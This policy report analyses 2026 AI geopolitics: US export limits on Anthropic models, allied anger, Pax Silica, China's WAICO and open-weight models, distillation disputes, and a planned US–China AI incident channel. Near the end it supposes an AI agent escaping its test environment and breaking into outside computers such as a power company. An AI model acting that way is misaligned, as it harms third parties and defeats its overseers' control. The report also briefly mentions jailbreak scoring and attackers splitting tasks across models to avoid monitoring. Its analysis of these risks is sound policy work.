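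The government had a better case for delaying the models than for dividing their users by nationality. Under the letter, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5, while a Japanese engineer protecting a hospital network could not. Officials used export law because it was the compulsory power available to them, as the president had made the new review system voluntary. The restrictions would also have been useful only briefly, since CEPA, a Washington think tank, expected Chinese systems with fewer safeguards to match Fable 5 within months. This matters less if the aim was to gain a few weeks for repairs, as the official said.

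Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who leads Pax Silica, said on 25 June that the administration managed releases carefully so that "friends and partners around the world" would not "get attacked or compromised in unintended ways". The National, which reported the remark in *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026), had asked him about Anthropic and received no direct answer. A State Department representative told the newspaper that American dominance in technology was compatible with protecting critical technologies. But those friends and partners had no warning of the limits, and their own defenders also lost access to the models.

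### What allied governments learned

Before June, American allies faced a mostly theoretical risk that a foreign supplier might cut off a model on its government's orders. In June it happened within hours, and Washington treated Britain the same way as its adversaries. The British institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, but that gave Britain no special access once the letter arrived. In February, according to the White House, the American delegation in New Delhi had presented a vision of "empowering global allies with cutting-edge and sovereign AI technologies".

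Allied governments also had trouble judging the motive for the restrictions. Anthropic was already in a bitter dispute with the administration over its refusal to let the government use its models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, wrote that he could not tell whether the restrictions were "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery", according to Fortune (2026). Allied officials had even less information than he did. Customers who believed the restrictions were aimed at Anthropic might switch to another American company, while those who believed the motive was security would expect similar restrictions on OpenAI's or Google's next model.

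Cameron Kerry, acting commerce secretary under President Obama, argued that the restrictions had damaged the administration's own plan to sell American AI abroad. He compared them to Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* (Kerry, 2026). When newspapers revealed how the NSA collected foreigners' data from American internet companies, Obama reassured the public that the programme did not apply to US citizens. This implied that it did apply to everyone else, and European governments and companies began looking for alternatives. The Obama administration later published more about its surveillance and added safeguards, but European courts still struck down two agreements on transferring data to the United States.

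Kerry thought the Anthropic restrictions repeated the mistake, because they "brand allies as adversaries". Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice president for technology, called them "another wake-up call". Foreign diplomats had already told Kerry they were frustrated that Project Glasswing had at first admitted only American participants. Kerry also criticised the sudden changes in policy. Within weeks, the administration had gone from opposing any regulation to a voluntary review, and then to shutting down the most advanced models. It had cut the review from 90 days to 30 in negotiations. Kerry wanted Congress to pass a law on reviewing frontier models, and the government to work with allies through the G7 and the network of national AI safety institutes.

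Ball, a member of the president's party, reached a similar conclusion. He told Axios that officials who would "arbitrarily and abruptly" cut off foreign access to the best models no longer considered the export strategy relevant (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026).

The commercial damage is harder to establish than the anger. Kerry notes that 46 countries were funding about 135 projects to build AI under their own control, but many of these must have begun before June. He wrote within three weeks of the cut-off, too early for evidence of lost sales. His comparison with the Snowden leaks is also imperfect. Customers could not undo years of secret surveillance, but they regained access to the Anthropic models within three weeks. However, they could keep using American services after the leaks, whereas in June 2026 they lost the service itself.

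Later reports support a moderate version of Kerry's argument. At the July discussion that Tanner and colleagues organised, speakers said several companies were turning to Chinese models, or mixing them with American ones, where American products were harder to get or afford. Capelouto (2026) found in *Token diplomacy* that the cut-off had caused massive disruption abroad and strengthened many governments' wish for independence from the United States.

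Full independence isn't realistic for most of these countries. A country that trained its own model would probably still need foreign chips, and Kerry and his colleagues had earlier concluded that not even the United States or China could supply every part of the AI industry alone. As a smaller precaution, governments could keep a second supplier, or an open-weight model that a ministry can run itself, for services that cannot stop. That would protect a tax office fairly well but do less for a cyber defence agency, which may need the strongest model available because attackers might have it.

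### The G7 at Évian

Five days after Lutnick's letter, the heads of several AI companies joined G7 leaders for lunch at Évian-les-Bains. France had invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce and the French company Mistral AI. Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea took part in the summit as partner countries.

Lutnick proposed at the summit that "trusted partners" get privileged access to the latest frontier models, according to CEPA's *US AI Export Controls Cause Furor*. Amodei called for something similar at the lunch, although his company's models were still suspended. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026), citing an anonymous source who had spoken to CNBC, reported that Amodei wanted countries to cooperate on "structured access" to frontier models and on chip trade, while excluding China. He also wanted them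 to work together against AI-assisted cyberattacks and bioterrorism.

Such a scheme could help allies by giving a Japanese bank or German power company a powerful model early enough to repair its systems. *Trade 'n Tech Dispatch*, a newsletter from ICAS, a Washington institute that studies relations with China, expected a similar arrangement to develop over time, with the US government and selected American companies receiving a model first, followed by other American companies and close allies. But that resembles President Biden's AI export rule, which also sorted countries into groups and which Trump had repealed. CEPA warned that access would become a privilege. Even a close ally's access would still depend on the US government's decision, and leaving out China would exclude the other country that develops frontier models.

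American officials also used "trusted partners" to mean three different things that month. In the executive order it meant organisations that would receive a model before the public, in Lutnick's letter of 26 June it meant the organisations on his list, and at Évian it meant friendly countries. A country could be a trusted partner in the last sense even if none of its hospitals or banks could use Mythos 5.

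The leaders adopted nine declarations at the summit, including one on protecting children online. They committed to services that are safe by design, coordinated action against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, and AI systems suited to a user's age, such as chatbots that adapt their language for children. They also wanted to move from separate national rules to a compatible framework. Tanner and colleagues report that the leaders also discussed secure supply chains, sharing information about incidents, and AI infrastructure. But the lunch produced no binding commitments, and several accounts described it as a conversation rather than a negotiation, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*.

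The leaders did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's main work on AI governance since 2023. Under its reporting framework, companies voluntarily answer a common set of questions about how they manage AI risks. Officials had updated the framework in May, and work was under way to get participants to use the OECD's system for classifying AI incidents.

The framework makes companies easier to compare but does not verify their answers. Participants may use its brand, but according to its website, this is not an endorsement of their practices. Tech Policy Press' *How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance at the G7* had proposed a council of governments, companies and others to review the answers and turn them into recommendations. The framework can continue without a mention from the leaders, but because it is voluntary, companies have less reason to answer difficult questions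 if heads of government seem to have lost interest.

### The industry's offer on standards

At Évian, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind asked for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would work closely with other democracies. Amodei urged governments to "resist the temptation to splinter", and Sam Altman of OpenAI told them not to hand their responsibilities over to labs like his.

Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, thinks governments should accept the offer but change it. In Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), he argues that the companies mainly want to avoid different rules in every country. He considers that aim reasonable, but says common technical standards alone would solve the companies' problem and let governments appear to be acting. He would add audited standards for behaviour, such as whether a company gives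 competitors fair access to its computing power.

Wheeler wants governments and civil society to help write the standards, and he wants the standards to be enforceable. His models come from finance. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, can blacklist countries that do not comply, making it harder for them to use financial markets. National regulators turned the Basel Committee's capital standards into rules that banks must follow.

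The AI proposal lacks the legal backing that the Basel standards had. Bank regulators already had legal power over banks when they adopted those standards, whereas Trump had just ruled out compulsory licences for AI models. The other six G7 governments could enforce a standard in their own markets, but an American-led body would struggle to impose obligations that the American government did not accept. If compliance were rewarded with access to the best models, as the task force rewards it with access to finance, the United States, which has most of those models, would have the most power to decide who complied.

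Wheeler's subjects also differ from those in the security dispute, and Lutnick could not have used an audit of fair competition to judge whether a jailbreak was serious. Anthropic and its partners, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, began work on a standard for that narrower question. Their draft scores a jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. If both sides had accepted such a scale before June, they could at least have argued about the same measurements. Because the companies would be grading faults in their own products, allied governments would want testers they trusted to check the scores.

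### What Pax Silica is for

Pax Silica deals more with AI's physical supply chain than with the models. The United States launched it in December 2025 with Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. According to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), the members want to depend less on vulnerable suppliers of critical minerals, energy and chips, and to build more factories and data centres in trusted countries. In practice, much of this means relying less on China, which dominates the supply of several of these minerals.

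The members of Pax Silica have good reason to cooperate because none of them controls the whole supply chain. Bean argues in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that even the United States needs other countries' minerals, factories, skills and investment. Pax Silica's central declaration, which governments sign to join, is not binding.

Ten more partners joined at the second summit on 25 and 26 June, according to Tanner and colleagues: the EU and three of its members (Germany, Greece and the Netherlands), five Latin American countries (Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama), and Kazakhstan. That brought the total to 24, and ITIF counted 25 by August. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presented membership as a way to strengthen supply chains and create business for European companies.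 The Commission signed while Fable 5 was still suspended, so European anger over the suspension did not stop the EU from cooperating with Washington on chips and minerals.

The United States and 34 others also signed a separate text at the summit, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs). A government could sign it without joining Pax Silica. Estonia, for example, signed as an observer, according to *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (Estonia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026).

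The signatories "support" rules that favour innovation, "plan to deepen" cooperation on supply chains, and "intend to work together" to help industry invest in data centres and expand access to computing power. They will also "explore opportunities" to export AI technology jointly. The text covers both open and closed models, but no signatory promises to supply any. It does not contain the word "safety". The consensus is nominal, much like the one in New Delhi, but has a narrower membership and a stronger emphasis on business.

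Helberg told the summit that governments "should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction", which was one of its main ideas. But that same day, the Commerce Department was restricting access to two models for everyone in the other 34 signatories' countries.

### Money, projects and access to models

In March the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund and hoped to attract private investors and sovereign wealth funds. Tanner and colleagues explain that the public money would come from a fund Congress had created under the CHIPS Act, a law to support the semiconductor industry. Bureaucracy Times, a small specialist outlet, could not establish in *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) how much of the $250 million Congress had approved or the department had spent.

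India announced more than $250 billion in infrastructure pledges at its summit, a thousand times as much as the public money pledged for Pax Silica. The Pax Silica money could pay for pilot projects or reduce the risk for private investors, but it is too small to build the supply chain.

The clearest project is Pax Pass, a system to speed trusted shipments of chips and minerals through Panama. Shippers would prove the origin of their cargo with cryptographic records, AI would help assess the risks, and approved goods would clear customs faster. The State Department offered grants of up to $50 million. If the pilot works, other members could use the system. It might also help enforce export controls by tracking where chips go. Officials would need a way to correct errors that kept honest companies off the trusted list.

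Bean, who supports Pax Silica, found few tangible results by the summer. Critics had called it unfocused and too centred on the United States, and questioned why Canada and Mexico were missing. Bean wanted the administration to announce definite investments and mineral contracts by the first anniversary in December 2026, because he thought partners would lose interest without clear benefits.

On 15 November ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration: Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United States, according to Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*. They proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, adopting advanced AI, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and technology security, but Bureaucracy Times noted that they left open how to carry this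 out. They also agreed to cooperate against unauthorised transfers of technology, which would help protect American companies' products.

It is less clear what members receive in return. In the July discussion, several participants asked what Pax Silica had to offer without a public plan, and after the Fable 5 episode many member governments wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models. Tanner and colleagues do not report that anyone gave that reassurance. The working group on adopting advanced AI could take up the question, but it would have to settle points that no American official addressed in June: how much warning an ally would get before a cut-off, whether it could see the evidence, and whether its hospitals and power companies could keep using a model in the meantime.

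## China's offer: open-weight models and the World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, about two weeks after Washington lifted its restrictions on Fable 5, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). President Xi Jinping announced it the next day at the World AI Conference. China was offering other governments a say in AI's rules, and Chinese companies were publishing strong models that no foreign government could switch off once they were downloaded.

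### From a speech to a treaty

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation at the previous year's conference, on 26 July 2025. China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) presented it as part of an effort to make AI governance more open, inclusive and equitable. Li also released a thirteen-point action plan covering safety, computing infrastructure, data standards and sustainable development. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found the proposal for the organisation "light on logistical and administrative details".

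That November, Xi promoted the idea at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders' meeting in Gyeongju, South Korea. APEC is a forum of 21 economies that includes China and the United States. Tanner and colleagues note that the United States skipped the leaders' meeting, which made it easier for Xi to present China as the champion of multilateral cooperation. By June 2026, Chinese officials were inviting all parties to join, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

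Eight more countries signed the treaty at the end of July, and by 9 November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members. China had just become the first to ratify. The organisation was still being set up nearly four months after the ceremony, and a ministry spokesperson said China would keep working to get it running (Cao and Sun, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua).

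### What the members agreed to

The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. Its purpose is to promote international cooperation and global governance, and to keep AI developing in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

A fuller official account, CCTV News' *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), puts capacity-building first. WAICO would arrange training, technical cooperation, joint research and exchanges on policy, so that developing countries benefit equally from AI. It would also match countries that need technology with those that can supply it, and encourage shared open-source projects. On governance, it would support the UN and help carry out the Global Digital Compact.

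Chinese officials have said much less about how WAICO will make decisions or pay for its work. CCTV reports that the agreement covers the organisation's structure, decision procedure and membership, but neither CCTV nor the ministry's summary describes them or mentions a budget. These details will determine how much influence the smaller members have. CCTV lists "sovereign equality" among the principles, which suggests that each member might have an equal vote. But if China supplies most of the money, staff and technology, it could have the most influence under almost any voting rule.

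Membership seems to carry few obligations. CCTV News reports that joining will not impose "unnecessary" constraints on a country's AI development or affect its cooperation with others. Neither official summary lists any requirement for members to test models, report incidents or supply technology to each other.

WAICO might have more effect through technical standards. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a group of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists harmonising standards and making systems work together among WAICO's main functions. If thirty health ministries adopted a common format for medical AI that Chinese products already used, American and European companies would have to adapt their products or lose the business, even though no treaty excluded them.

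China has helped shape international technology standards before. Capelouto reports that Chinese companies helped shape UN standards on facial recognition and surveillance, which many developing countries adopted. China also led the drafting of UN rules on automated driving, which all the major car-making powers supported, including China's competitors.

### Who joined and who did not

The founders come from Asia, Africa, Latin America and Europe, according to the Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). They include Indonesia, Pakistan, Laos and four Central Asian states. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also names Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela and ten African countries. Eight more countries signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister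 Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026): Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam.

The official list of regions leaves out North America and Oceania, and none of the founders named in these sources belongs to the G7 or the EU. Officials from 102 countries and international organisations attended the Shanghai conference, but most of the governments there did not sign. Some may have needed more time, as the later signatures suggest.

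Countries can, however, join both WAICO and the American-led groups. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later, and neither group has so far made it choose. Its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, told the Shanghai conference that WAICO could become a leading institution in global AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). A country with minerals to sell and a shortage of AI systems has good reason to join both groups.

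### Xi's argument for openness

In his speech on 17 July, Xi urged governments to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open source". He asked them to oppose "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI" and putting one country's security above that of others. He also said AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country". He did not name the United States, but Capelouto and other observers took it to be his target.

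China has been making this argument for several years. In *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, Sheehan traces it to Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, which criticised countries for "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI". Sheehan sums up the message as an offer to be the open partner who helps others build their own capabilities.

The June restrictions, which covered even hospitals and banks in allied countries, made Xi's complaint about national security more persuasive. But his principle provides no way to determine when a security concern is legitimate. A model that could help an attacker break into a hospital's computers would endanger Chinese hospitals as well as American ones.

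### What China offers in practice

The most useful part of the offer is capable models that are free to download. Capelouto calls this "token diplomacy", after the small units of text that AI models process and companies charge for. China built ports, railways and telecoms networks abroad under its earlier Belt and Road Initiative. Its officials and executives now also promote cheap AI and training in how to use it. They promoted both to ministers from countries including Pakistan, Russia and Zambia during the UN's meetings in Geneva in July.

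*Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan's (2026) testimony to a US House of Representatives committee, says that Chinese cloud companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent are also expanding in emerging markets. At the Shanghai conference, China's economic planning agency published a collection of successful AI projects from more than twenty countries and a plan for cooperation in eight areas, including computing, open-source systems and security. Earlier, a Chinese research academy launched a scheme in Geneva for organisations to pool their tests of AI models, which could help countries that cannot afford to design their own tests.

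China can offer other countries more software than computing power. Chan reports that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. American export controls also limit China's supply of advanced chips. Alvin Wang Graylin reports in the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that Chinese laboratories have adapted to the shortage but still want more high-end chips. Open weights partly avoid this problem because whoever downloads a model has to supply the computers to run it. China can therefore spread its models much more widely than if it had to run them for every user.

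### Why governments want open weights

Open weights let a ministry keep its data in the country and keep its model running even if relations with the supplier's government break down. After the Fable 5 episode, officials could judge the second advantage from experience.

Cost and quality matter too. Chan told the committee that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, and that developers were building more new models on Chinese models than on American ones. Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, since a developer may download a model many times or try it once and delete it. Teams from Japan to Africa used Chinese models, as did Airbnb for its customer service. American companies also publish some open-weight models, including Google's Gemma, but Chan argued that they have weaker commercial reasons to release their strongest ones.

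Governments also no longer have to accept a large drop in quality. In April, Chan put the best Chinese models several months or more behind the American frontier. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reported that by August, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ranked third on the Vals Index of model performance, behind two Claude models. It also noted that K3 was much cheaper to run than the leading American models.

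Still, a free model can be expensive to use. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to a headline published alongside MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory. A government would need a group of specialised chips to answer one official's questions at a useful speed, and many more to serve a whole civil service. If it rents those chips abroad, it depends on a foreign supplier again. A poor country would have more control over a smaller model, but smaller models are usually less capable.

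### Objections to Chinese models, and the replies

Many of the officials Capelouto met in Geneva were wary of Chinese models. One reason is that the developers have not disclosed their training data, so a buyer cannot check whether a model learned from unreliable or biased material. Open weights let outside researchers run their own tests without asking the supplier, but even altering the weights does not reveal what a model learned from. The same objection applies to most American models, since leading American companies also keep much of their training data secret.

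A more specific worry is that Chinese models may frame answers politically. Capelouto gives the example of an economic agency that studies semiconductor policy using an assistant based on DeepSeek, a Chinese model. One group of testers found that China's views on Taiwan's chip industry could affect the answers. Samm Sacks, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, replies that Chinese open models do not censor uniformly. Some answer questions abroad that they might refuse inside China, and users can change the restrictions because they have the weights. An article in the magazine Noema adds that Western models also have built-in behaviour.

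Sacks's reply works best against outright refusals, which users can easily notice. A slanted answer is harder to catch, and someone has to suspect the slant before trying to correct it. An agency could put the same sensitive questions to several models and compare the answers, but it would need staff with the time and knowledge. The risk is also large for an official writing a paper on Taiwan but very small for a farmer asking about a diseased crop.

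The US State Department's main objection was dependence. A spokesperson told Capelouto that Chinese offers begin with "promises of partnership that give way to dependency on Chinese infrastructure". Open weights carry less of this risk than a service that someone else runs, because China cannot recall a copy. But a country that has built its public services around a Chinese model will want the next version, and Chinese companies may decide not to publish it. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, notes recent speculation that they will have to stop publishing their models. Bigger models cost more to train, so companies need more revenue, and it is easier to charge for a closed model. The older copy would keep working, which would give a government more time to find an alternative than customers had in June.

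Because users can alter the weights, a ministry can remove a model's political restrictions, but a criminal can also remove its refusal to write malicious code. Chan reports that the US government's testers at CAISI, among others, found Chinese models easier to jailbreak than American ones even before anyone modified them. He also warns that an attacker could divide a task between American and Chinese models so that no single company sees enough to become suspicious. He therefore recommends that the United States and China develop common safety protocols and share information about suspicious use.

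This last objection is also the hardest for a buyer to deal with alone. A ministry that chooses a biased model mostly harms its own work, but the victims of an attack may live in a country that had no part in choosing or releasing the model.

Tanzania and Cameroon show how governments can use Chinese technology without relying on it for everything. Chinese companies built Tanzania's national fibre network, and Chinese state loans paid for it. Yet Nkundwe Mwasaga, who heads the country's ICT Commission, told Capelouto that "America leads the pack" in AI and that China was just catching up. He is developing a national system on which local start-ups can use either Chinese or American models. Three days after Capelouto's article appeared, Tanzania's ambassador in Beijing signed the WAICO agreement.

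In Cameroon, the director of the state IT agency described a pilot of a small model for civil servants, trained on government data. The model runs on an IBM mainframe, so Cameroon controls the data but depends on an American company for the machine. Two officials' accounts, both from one reporter, are not enough to establish what most African governments want, but they suggest that joining a Chinese organisation or having Chinese cables does not necessarily determine which AI a country uses.

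### Kimi K3 and the dispute over distillation

The release of Kimi K3 started a dispute over how Chinese companies had made such good models with fewer chips. American officials suspected distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. According to Asia Times, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 21 July that the administration was finding evidence that Chinese models were built on American ones. He later posted, "Open source is not open season on American IP." Asia Times also reported that the US government might sanction Moonshot for distilling Anthropic's Fable.

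Anthropic had already attributed large distillation campaigns to several Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had documented similar ones. According to Chan, the campaigns used networks of accounts to hide who was sending the queries. From the American point of view, distillation lets a competitor avoid much of the cost of research and defeats the purpose of chip controls. If the competitor then publishes the weights, it gives away abilities that the original company had offered only under its own monitoring.

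Chinese commentators saw a different motive. On 26 July, the state newspaper Global Times wrote that Chinese open models had alarmed the leading American laboratories and that "the United States' panic makes sense". It argued that Washington no longer expected to defeat China outright and was trying to prolong its lead. China's embassy in Washington told Capelouto that it opposed "imposing technological barriers". These responses mostly concern American intentions and do not establish how Moonshot trained K3.

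Chan takes a middle position in his testimony. He considers the campaigns serious and wants to prevent them, but says distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent. Chinese laboratories have also published real advances that American researchers recognise. Moonshot, for example, developed a way for a model to handle up to a million tokens of text at once with much less computing and memory. Chan testified in April, before the dispute over K3, so his general point does not settle that case.

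The dates make it unlikely that Fable 5 was the main source of K3's abilities. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public for three days in June and again from 1 July, and the dispute over K3 began within about three weeks of that second release. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers to refine a model in that time, but only if it had already done most of the training. It could also have used older American models. Anthropic's account records and Moonshot's training data would be much better evidence than the similarity of the two models' answers, and an examiner whom both sides trusted would have to see them.

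The dispute affects how much other governments can rely on the Chinese offer. American sanctions could not erase copies of K3 that people had already downloaded, but the sanctions might make banks, universities and cloud companies with American business reluctant to use the model, and leave Moonshot with less money for the next version.

### The APEC meetings in China

China also hosted APEC in 2026, which gave it a forum on AI that included the United States. According to the programme Tanner and colleagues set out beforehand, digital and AI ministers would meet on 23 July and were expected to issue a joint statement. The next day, China's internet regulator would host a forum intended to produce an "action initiative" on AI development. A meeting on 25 July was meant to produce a similar initiative on data for economic growth. The programme also included workshops on public AI skills and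 industrial uses of AI.

These were the host's plans, so they show what China wanted to discuss but not what the other members accepted. They emphasised growth, skills and adoption, which the American government also favours, and none of the planned texts was declared to be about safety. APEC works by consensus and its commitments are not binding, so an agreement there would be easier to reach than one on open weights or export controls, and would show less about how far Washington and Beijing agree.

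### Substance or display

Analysts disagree about how substantial China's AI diplomacy is. Chan writes in his newsletter that China's moves are symbolically significant but "don't have much substance". Chatham House takes the effort more seriously. It argues that strong, cheap open models support China's attempt to become a rule-setter, and that China is courting the Global South so that those countries will help it set the norms. The Carnegie Endowment likewise saw even the sketchy 2025 proposal as a sign that China intended to shape and sustain global institutions.

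Guterres's support gave WAICO some legitimacy. He attended the signing, called the organisation a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, and said every nation needed a seat at the table. He had been making the same argument for the UN's own work on AI, so his praise may reflect his wish for wider participation more than his view of WAICO's design.

So far, Chan's judgement fits the organisation better, and Chatham House's fits the models. WAICO has a treaty, a headquarters city and 38 founding members, but by early November it had not begun regular work, and officials had announced no budget for it. The models were already in use around the world and did not depend on WAICO. The organisation could still become important if it trained large numbers of officials, or if its members began buying AI according to common standards, but neither would guarantee them a supply of models. Nothing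 in the official summaries obliges Chinese companies to keep publishing their weights, which is the part of China's offer that many governments value most.

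## The US–China talks of 2026: agreement on incidents, not on rules

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. In Washington, they agreed to set up a channel for their governments to warn each other about serious AI incidents. They did not agree on any limit to what AI companies may build or release, and their disputes over chips and distillation continued.

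### The May summit and the New York talks

The two governments had already discussed AI under President Biden. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) lists AI risks among the subjects they had worked on since November 2023. Biden and Xi also agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, a month before his administration cut off foreign access to Fable 5. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the leaders had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Guo wanted the two countries to promote AI's development and improve its governance.

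Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, described a narrower plan that month. He told CNBC that the governments would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP). Bessent and Guo may have meant the same talks, but such a protocol would cover only a small part of AI governance.

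The talks took place in New York in September, during wider trade negotiations. Bessent met Chinese vice premier He Lifeng and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents related to national security. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that China's commerce ministry called this the two countries' first dialogue on AI, but Biden's officials had discussed AI with Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024. Including AI in the trade talks brought it to senior negotiators' attention. It also let each side withhold cooperation on AI until it got something on tariffs or chips.

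### What the leaders agreed in Washington

Reports of the September summit conflict. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reported only a promise to keep talking and to discuss a notification mechanism. It quoted the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, as saying there were "no specific new AI developments". Trump had also played down the subject, posting on the morning of 24 September that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department.

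The official statements describe a firmer agreement. The White House released its fact sheet on 25 September, and China published a list of eight outcomes the next day. Both governments said they had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The American terms below come from Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese terms come from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

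| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "Super Intelligence Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Next exchange | By November | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | Agreement to set up a channel | Agreement to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| Name for the technology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | "AI" throughout |

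The written statements are better evidence than the remarks, because each government chose its words carefully and both reported the same agreement. Greer appears to have spoken before the White House published its text. He may also have meant that the leaders added nothing to what Bessent and He had discussed in New York. So the two governments did reach a narrow deal on incidents, but they left the arrangements to be built later.

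The channel was still a plan seven weeks later. On 10 November, Bessent said the two sides had agreed to establish it, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A Chinese-language report of the same speech, 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), described it as a channel the United States hoped to build with China. The governments moved faster on trade, and their new Board of Trade held its first meeting on 13 November, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

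The two sides used different names for the technology, a small sign of how little they had settled. The Trump administration calls AI in general "superintelligence", a word that usually means AI far more capable than people. China kept saying "AI", including after the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November.

That meeting added little. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Xinhua's account does not mention the incident channel or a session of the dialogue. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance, reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails" but did not list any. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026)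 reported no new agreement on advanced technology from the three-way talks with President Putin of Russia that day. The "guardrails" may just be another name for the September plan. The leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December.

### How an incident channel would work

Neither government has published a procedure. Bessent gave an outline in his November speech: either country could promptly alert the other to a serious incident involving its own models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). In practice, an alert would probably go through these steps:

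1. A company or agency notices a failure, for example that an AI agent has left its test environment and broken into outside computers.
2. It tells its own government.
3. Officials decide whether the incident is serious enough to report, and remove details that would reveal secrets or help someone repeat it.
4. A designated office tells its counterpart what happened, which systems are in danger and whether the incident is still going on.
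5. The other government checks the information, warns its own hospitals, banks or power companies, and asks questions.

The main benefit would be to stop an accident from looking like an attack. Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese power company without anyone telling it to. Chinese investigators trace the intrusion to American servers and suspect the US government. A quick message with technical evidence would give China a reason to wait before retaliating. Bessent said that one aim of the dialogue was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

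The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement in 1971 to notify each other of accidents that might cause a nuclear explosion. But a channel only works if someone answers and believes the message. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A government that had ordered a cyberattack might also claim it was an accident, so the receiving side would want logs or other evidence it could check itself.

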